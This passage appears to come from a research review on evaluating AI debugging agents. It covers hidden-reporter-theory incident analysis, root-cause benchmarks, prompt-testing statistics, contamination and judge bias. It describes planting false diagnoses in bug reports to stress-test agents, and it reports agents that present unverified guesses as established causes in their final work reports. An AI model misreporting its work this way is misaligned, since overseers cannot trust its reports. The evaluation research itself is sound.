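CoHarden's first prompt warns the agent about the reporter's beliefs, but the agent still reads them. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl et al., 2026) describes a system that hides those beliefs from most of its agents. The system investigates failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks, each recorded in a short report and several gigabytes of data. It first removes any suggested cause from the report and rewrites the rest as a neutral description of what happened. It then selects the relevant measurements, mostly with ordinary code, and uses a model to condense them into a timeline.

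Four agents analyse the incident in separate sessions without knowing the reporter's theory. One builds a fault tree, one looks for unusual explanations, one traces the code, and one searches recent changes. A fifth agent gets the theory and has to look for evidence for and against it. The system then merges and ranks all the hypotheses, giving more weight to those that several agents reached independently.

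In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp and in some repeated runs drove onto it. The truck searched for dangerous terrain only below a certain speed, and it had briefly exceeded its speed limit, which switched the search off and hid the edge. The reporter had noticed the excess speed and blamed the speed control. A single agent with the same model and tools as the divided system read the whole report and gave three hypotheses, all of which followed the reporter and missed the fault. In the divided system, one of the agents that hadn't seen the reporter's theory connected the excess speed to the terrain search. It could do this only because the neutral description had kept the observation about speed and dropped the reporter's explanation.

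In another incident, discarding the theory would have been a mistake, because only the agent that examined it found the right cause. Two Volvo engineers gave that agent's hypothesis the top score. In a third incident, the theory was wrong, but the agent testing it came across the real fault. When the truck restarted, its tilt alarm reported a safe angle until a timer ran out, and the truck finished unloading before then.

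Seegers and colleagues tested 12 incidents, all with Claude Sonnet 5. The divided system named the faulty file among its top three hypotheses in 10 incidents and the single agent in 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The divided system cost $8.69 per incident, and the single agent cost $0.94. Only six of the reports contained a theory, and only the ramp case clearly shows an agent anchoring on a wrong one. The two systems also differed in the number of agents and the amount of computation, so the ramp case can't prove that hiding the theory caused the different result.

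Ranking by agreement can also put a correct hypothesis too low. The correct hypothesis about the ramp came third because only one agent had found it. The engineers also disagreed about what counts as correct. One accepted at least one of the top three hypotheses in nine incidents, while the other did so in only four.

Someone using a single coding agent could try a simpler version of this by starting one session with only the observations from the bug report and a second to test the reporter's explanation.

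### Prepared evidence or free access

Two studies of incidents in web services appear to disagree about how much to prepare the evidence in advance. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *EviRCA* that ordinary code should find the anomalies and the model should only interpret them. Their code compares each measurement with its normal behaviour over the whole day, then writes an "evidence card" for each anomaly. The card lists the affected component, the anomaly's start time, the supporting measurements and some possible reasons. If several programs on one machine slow down together, the code writes a card for the machine. The model reads the cards and can get more detail through a few fixed tools, but it can't write its own analysis.

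Wang and colleagues tested EviRCA on OpenRCA, a benchmark of 335 incidents from a bank, a telecom company and an online marketplace. EviRCA correctly diagnosed 40.6% and 43.9% of the incidents with two different models, while earlier methods with the same models reached at most 15.2%. It also used 15 to 26 times fewer tokens. The remaining errors came mostly from misjudging evidence already contained in the cards.

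*Free to Look, Free to Reason* reports that simple set-ups beat agents with a purpose-built procedure. It covers 90 incidents from eight datasets. The averages below are for GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5:

| Method | Correct component ranked first |
|---|---|
| Codex, writing its own analysis of the raw data | 77% |
| One call to the model with a package of evidence | 65% |
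| Best of five published agents | 53% |
| Best method without a language model | 39% |

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because their "purpose-built" designs differ in kind. The published agents in the second study mostly fix how the model investigates. One of them missed the failed inventory service because its procedure never read the logs. EviRCA fixes how code extracts the evidence but lets the model choose which cards to examine. The second study didn't test EviRCA because EviRCA needs a hand-written description of each system. Both studies tested RCA-Agent, in which one model plans and another writes code to explore the data, and in each it did worse than the study's preferred approach.

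One of the simple set-ups also depends on prepared evidence. Before the single call to the model, code collects the measurements that changed, request statistics, recurring log messages and system events. In the inventory incident, messages about refused connections to the inventory had risen from 43 to 609, while messages about successful stock checks had fallen from 3,205 to 0. Given the collected evidence, GPT-6 Luna found the cause in one call.

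The scores aren't comparable, because the two studies count different things as correct. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* scores only whether the first component named is right. An OpenRCA task may require the time, the component and the reason, and an agent gets no credit unless every required answer is correct. An agent that gets each of the three right 75% of the time, independently, would get all three right in 0.75³ ≈ 42% of cases.

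The incidents also differ. The second study excluded incidents with several faults, missing data or no visible evidence of the fault, and only 14 of its 90 cases come from OpenRCA. Some incidents that EviRCA failed to diagnose may have been impossible to diagnose from the data.

The result could also depend on the model. The simple set-ups reached 60–71% with GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, but 74–87% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A model that writes good queries has less need for code to find the anomalies, whereas a weaker one may miss them in the raw data.

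Codex's lead over the single call suggests that access to the raw data helps, although Codex could also take many more steps. Neither study rules out combining the two approaches. One way to test the combination is to run Codex on the same incidents with and without EviRCA's cards, using the same model and scoring, and leave it free to check the cards against the raw data.

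## Testing whether a prompt for wider search works

None of the prompt experiments so far compares an instruction to search more widely with neutral text of the same length. Anyone who wants to rely on such an instruction should therefore test it on their own model and bugs. A fair test could go like this:

1. Collect two groups of recent bugs with confirmed causes. In the distant-cause bugs, the cause is in a different component from the error. In the control bugs, it is in the function where the error appears.
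2. Before any run, write variant tests for each bug and list the answers that count as the right cause.
3. Write four prompts: a plain one, a neutral one, one for backward tracing and one for lateral exploration. Give the last three the same length.
4. Run the agent on every bug with every prompt, in random order. Keep the model, the tools and the limit on steps the same.
5. In every run, ask for one final cause, which may lie outside the code the agent can edit.
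6. Record the cause the agent named, the causes it tested, the result on the variant tests, and the cost in steps and tokens.
7. Compare the prompts bug by bug. Choose the main comparison in advance, preferably lateral against neutral.

### Choosing the bugs

The first step can follow *DistDebug-Bench*, whose annotators recorded how far each crash was from its fix. Whoever sorts the bugs shouldn't know how the language model did on them. Bugs whose cause is in neighbouring code are best left out.

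Testing on bugs with distant causes matters because a search prompt has little room to help on an ordinary mix of bugs. *From Finding to Fixing* reports that GPT-5.6 Luna solved 73.4% of SWE-bench Verified from the issue text alone, and 80.0% when it was also given the cause and the names of the functions or classes to change. A prompt that only advises the model how to search can hardly do better than one that contains this information. When the researchers removed clues about the location from the issues, giving the model the same information raised the rate from 68.4% to 81.4%, a gain of 13 points instead of 6.6.

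The control bugs show whether the prompt does harm elsewhere, as permission to make no change did with half-fixed bugs.

### Wording the prompts

The plain prompt contains only the task. Each of the others adds 44 words:

```text
Neutral:
Read the report and the relevant code carefully before you begin.
Keep your work organised and follow the project's conventions.
Write clear code and avoid unrelated changes. Check your work
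before you submit it, and finish with a short summary of what you did.
```

In backward tracing, the model starts from the wrong value or error in the report, finds where that value came from, and checks this by running the code. It repeats these steps until it reaches the point where correct state first becomes wrong, and repairs the code only there.

Lateral exploration:
Before you edit, name three possible causes in different components,
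layers or kinds of fault. For each, run one check whose result could
rule it out. Repair the cause that fits all the results. If none
fits, look for more causes somewhere else entirely.
```

The last two prompts both tell the agent to run checks, so a difference between their results mostly reflects where the agent looks. The neutral prompt shows how much of any gain comes from extra text and a general reminder to be careful.

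That control can change the conclusion. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026) tested a popular set of coding instructions based on Karl Popper's idea that people should try to refute their own theories. The comparison included sham text of equal length and a version with only the labels. The full instructions did 1.2 points worse than the sham text on one measure and 2.4 points better on another, short of the 5-point improvement the researchers had set in advance as the minimum.

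*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) separates such influences by adding one at a time. Its main comparison of code-repair prompts changed the failing code, an instruction about the failure and the length of the prompt all at once. The researchers therefore tested a version that added only the instruction, which lengthened the prompt from an average of 406 characters to 478. They detected no effect, but they note that this doesn't prove there is none.

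The tools need to stay fixed because they can matter more than the prompt. In *DistDebug-Bench*, changing the agent harness lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's recall of causal blocks by almost 10 percentage points.

### Planting a false lead

An evaluator can test more directly for anchoring by adding a plausible but wrong diagnosis to the bug report. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, took this idea from real reports. One concerned `f1_score`, a function that rates a machine-learning model's predictions. When a user asked for an average over certain labels, the function ignored the selection and averaged over all labels. The user blamed the wrong result on the selection including label 0. An agent believed the user and added special treatment for label 0, which left the cause in place.

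Zhang and colleagues create such cases on purpose:

1. They choose issues from SWE-bench Verified that at least three of five earlier models had solved, so that difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a failure.
2. A model, o4-mini, reads the issue and the reference patch and writes two or three professional-sounding sentences that blame something close to the true cause. It may not reveal the true cause or propose a code change. The researchers append these sentences to the issue.
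3. SWE-agent, running on GPT-4.1, works on the altered issue. The researchers cut the trajectory at the point where the agent has gathered the relevant information and is about to act.
4. Each tested model reads the trajectory up to there and writes the next thought and action. As judge, o4-mini gives 2 points if the model resists the false diagnosis, 1 if it shows some doubt and 0 if it accepts the diagnosis.

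The share of zeros ranged from 20.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 49.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, with GPT-4o at 34.8%. DeepSeek's reasoning model had only 5.3%, but some trajectories were too long for it, so its result is incomplete. All these models are from 2024 and 2025. The test covers a single step, so a model that scored 0 might have noticed its mistake later. The judge agreed with people on only 75.6% of 160 samples from across the benchmark, including other kinds of test.

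Newer models also follow wrong leads at first but often leave them. In *From Finding to Fixing*, agents received suggestions from automatic search tools, and sometimes every suggested file was wrong. In these cases, GPT-5.6 Luna began in a suggested file 66–100% of the time, depending on the tool and benchmark. It later reached a file that the reference patch changes in 67–91% of the runs that began there, compared with only 35–67% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The researchers also read 40 runs in which none of the suggested locations was right. In 23 of them, the agent kept its main edit in the suggested code, and 9 of those patches passed the tests. In the other 17, it made its main edit elsewhere, and 13 passed.

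An evaluator can test a prompt this way by letting the agent finish each bug both with and without the false lead. For the price program, the lead could be "The export ends with an empty line, and `parse_price` returns `None` for it." This lead is believable because the parser does return `None` for an empty line, and it points the agent to the guard in `total`. If lateral exploration protects against anchoring, the lead should reduce the number of correct diagnoses less with the prompt that asks for it than with the neutral one.

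Some bugs in the test should come with a true lead from the reporter instead of a false one. Otherwise, a prompt that makes the agent distrust every reporter would look ideal, even though reporters are sometimes right.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent works on 200 distant-cause bugs, once with the plain prompt and once with the lateral one. It names the right cause for 90 bugs with the plain prompt and for 106 with the lateral one:

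| | Found with lateral prompt | Missed with lateral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Found with plain prompt | 76 | 14 |
| Missed with plain prompt | 30 | 80 |

The 76 bugs in which the agent found the cause both times and the 80 in which it missed the cause both times don't help to decide which prompt is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 44. If the prompts were equally good, each of these bugs would be as likely to favour one prompt as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact version of the test calculates how often 44 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 14:

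p = 2 × [C(44, 0) + C(44, 1) + … + C(44, 14)] / 2⁴⁴ ≈ 0.023

C(44, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k heads in 44 tosses, and the factor of 2 covers uneven splits in either direction. Two equally good prompts would produce a gap at least this large in about 2% of such tests. An ordinary comparison of 45% with 53% would give p ≈ 0.11, because it treats the two prompts as if they were tested on different bugs.

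On 100 control bugs, the agent finds 80 causes with the plain prompt and 73 with the lateral one. With the lateral prompt, it finds 4 causes that it missed with the plain prompt and misses 11 that it had found. A fair coin tossed 15 times would give a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time (p ≈ 0.12).

The first result is fairly good evidence that this model finds more distant causes with the lateral prompt than with the plain one. The size of the gain is much less certain. The estimate is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 14.

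The prompt may still do harm on control bugs. The second result is an estimated loss of 7 points, with an interval from a loss of about 15 to a gain of less than 1. If both estimates are right, the gain and the loss cancel out when about 47% of the bugs have distant causes. A team with a smaller share of such bugs would do better with the plain prompt, and might save the lateral one for bugs that a first attempt didn't fix.

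These results also don't show that lateral exploration caused the gain, because the neutral prompt might have helped just as much. Nor do they show that the patches got better. In a pilot with six bugs from *DistDebug-Bench*, having a good diagnosis instead of none raised the share of attempts in which a repair agent edited the faulty block from 11.1% to 50.0%, but half of the attempts still missed it.

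The two groups may differ for a reason other than distance. The control bugs were easier, so the agent had more correct answers to lose and fewer to gain. An evaluator could check this by using control bugs that the agent finds as hard as the distant ones.

The more comparisons an evaluator makes, the more likely one of them is to look significant by chance. *From Finding to Fixing* used exact McNemar tests for 18 comparisons of agents with and without suggested locations. The smallest p-value was 0.006, but it rose to 0.107 after Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest of 18 p-values by 18. In the invented example, if each of the three longer prompts were compared with the plain one and 0.023 were the smallest p-value, the correction would raise it to about 0.07. Evaluators should therefore choose the main comparison in advance.

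### Bugs the model has seen before

A model that has memorised the official fix for a bug can name the cause with any prompt. Such bugs usually produce ties and hide a real difference between the prompts. They could also favour the lateral prompt, because a model that lists several causes has more chances to recognise the memorised one.

Memory seems to matter most for hard bugs. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed contaminated tasks from SWE-bench Verified and recalculated the scores of the ten best entries. Every score fell by more than 20% of its value on tasks that should take a developer one to four hours, but by less than 10% on tasks of up to an hour. Bugs with distant causes tend to be hard, so memory is especially likely to inflate scores on them.

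A model is relying on memory if it names the right file before it has seen any code. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a test that gives a model the issue text piece by piece, without access to the repository, and records whether it recalls the affected files, the logic of the repair or the patch itself. *DistDebug-Bench* includes a similar check on 66 reports that don't name the faulty code. Without the repository, models found 17.1% of the faulty functions when given the issue's number and 21.1% when not, compared with 46.7% with the repository. The number evidently didn't help them recall the fix, although they may still have seen the bugs in training.

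Comparing an agent's patches with the official fix is less conclusive. *DDBench* (2026) did this for 204 passing patches and found that 44 shared no line with the official fix and 38 were logically equivalent to it. An agent may write an equivalent patch from memory, but it may also arrive at one independently, because some bugs have only one natural repair.

Choosing bugs that developers fixed after the model's training ended removes most of this problem, but the agent may still find the answer in the repository's history. In *DistDebug-Bench*, an automatic check for the original issue number in the agent's reasoning and tool use flagged 102 of 360 attempts by GPT-5.4. After the researchers deleted all later commits from the repositories, it flagged 4.

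If suspicious bugs remain, the evaluator can repeat the comparison without them. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic did something similar when it reported benchmark scores for Claude Opus 4.7.

### Longer prompts that buy more steps

Agents with the same step limit may do different amounts of work. In *From Finding to Fixing*, agents could take up to 250 steps, but GPT-5.6 Luna used only 12.2 on average on SWE-bench Verified. Prompting an agent to make three checks will probably make it work longer, and extra work can help wherever it is directed. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, eight ordinary attempts per issue solved more issues than a single attempt.

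The recorded step counts show whether extra steps could explain a gain. If the agent takes 30 steps with the lateral prompt and 15 with the neutral one, the evaluator can tell the neutral agent to keep working on the same bug until it has used 30 steps. If the gain disappears, it came from the extra steps. Comparing only runs that happened to have the same length won't show this, because hard bugs also make runs longer. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) uses both controls in its code repair experiments, with a placebo prompt and an equal limit on how much the model writes.

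### Causes that the agent lists but never tests

An agent can appear to follow the lateral prompt by naming three possible causes and then repairing the first. The records will then show more causes named but the same number tested. If the agent also finds more root causes, something other than additional testing must explain the improvement.

Agents also present guesses as findings. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined false statements in agents' reports.

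Of the 42 faulty technical explanations the paper describes, 25 presented a cause as established although no observation had isolated it. In one case, an app played no sound. An earlier assessment had suggested that an audio stream might not be receiving data, and the agent's final report stated this as fact. The agent had only shown that its replacement code could be built, which doesn't explain why the old code played no sound.

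Unchecked beliefs of this kind are a common source of failure. *Failure as a Process* (2026) analysed 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents and traced 30.7% of the decisive errors to a false premise, more than to any other trigger.

### Judges that reward confident explanations

The lateral prompt may produce longer and more confident explanations, and a model judging them may score them on style. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two answers sound more confident and measured how far the judges' verdicts moved. They moved by 4 to 11 percentage points with a standard judging prompt, depending on the model, and by at most 2 points with another prompt.

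Letting the judge check the facts doesn't fully solve this. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved. It still marked the run as a failure because it had been given a false note, attributed to an expert, that something was wrong.

A warning sign is that the judge's scores rise but the results on variant tests don't. To prevent this, the evaluator can reduce each diagnosis to one plain sentence that gives the component, the function or setting, and what goes wrong there. The judge then compares this sentence with the list of accepted causes, without seeing the prompt or the rest of the explanation. The evaluator can also test the judge beforehand by wording wrong answers with certainty and right ones with doubt, a method from *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026).

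### Variation between runs

The same agent with the same prompt gets different results from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, in two scaffolds and at two temperatures (settings for how randomly a model chooses its words). The best and worst runs of a single configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Even at temperature 0, which should remove the randomness, the standard deviation could exceed 1.5 points.

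Scores vary more on a smaller test. With 200 bugs instead of 500, a standard deviation of 1.5 points would grow to about 1.5 × √(500/200) ≈ 2.4, and the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 × √2 ≈ 3.4. A gain of 3 points would then be very weak evidence of an improvement, while the 8 points in the invented example are more than twice the standard deviation.

Newer models also vary between runs, some more than others. Over three runs of *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of web development, the standard deviation was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. Vague bug reports seem to make results less stable. When reports in *DistDebug-Bench* had no stack trace, GPT-5.5 gave inconsistent diagnoses for 12 of the 42 bugs whose reports named none of the faulty code, and for 2 of the 16 whose reports named the faulty method.

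*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a small p-value doesn't make a comparison of single scores reliable. This is a little too strict for McNemar's test, which already allows for random variation as long as the runs are independent. The test can't allow for something that affects all runs with one prompt, such as a model update between the plain runs and the lateral runs. Running the prompts in random order keeps such a change from affecting only one of them.

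A single test can also miss a real effect. If the true gain were 8 points, a new test with 200 similar bugs would reach p < 0.05 only about two times in three. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a gain of 2 points on the 500 tasks takes about 9 runs, and a gain of 1 point about 36. For the same number of runs, new bugs add more information than repeats of old ones. But someone has to confirm the cause of each new bug and write variant tests for it, so repeating runs is often less work.
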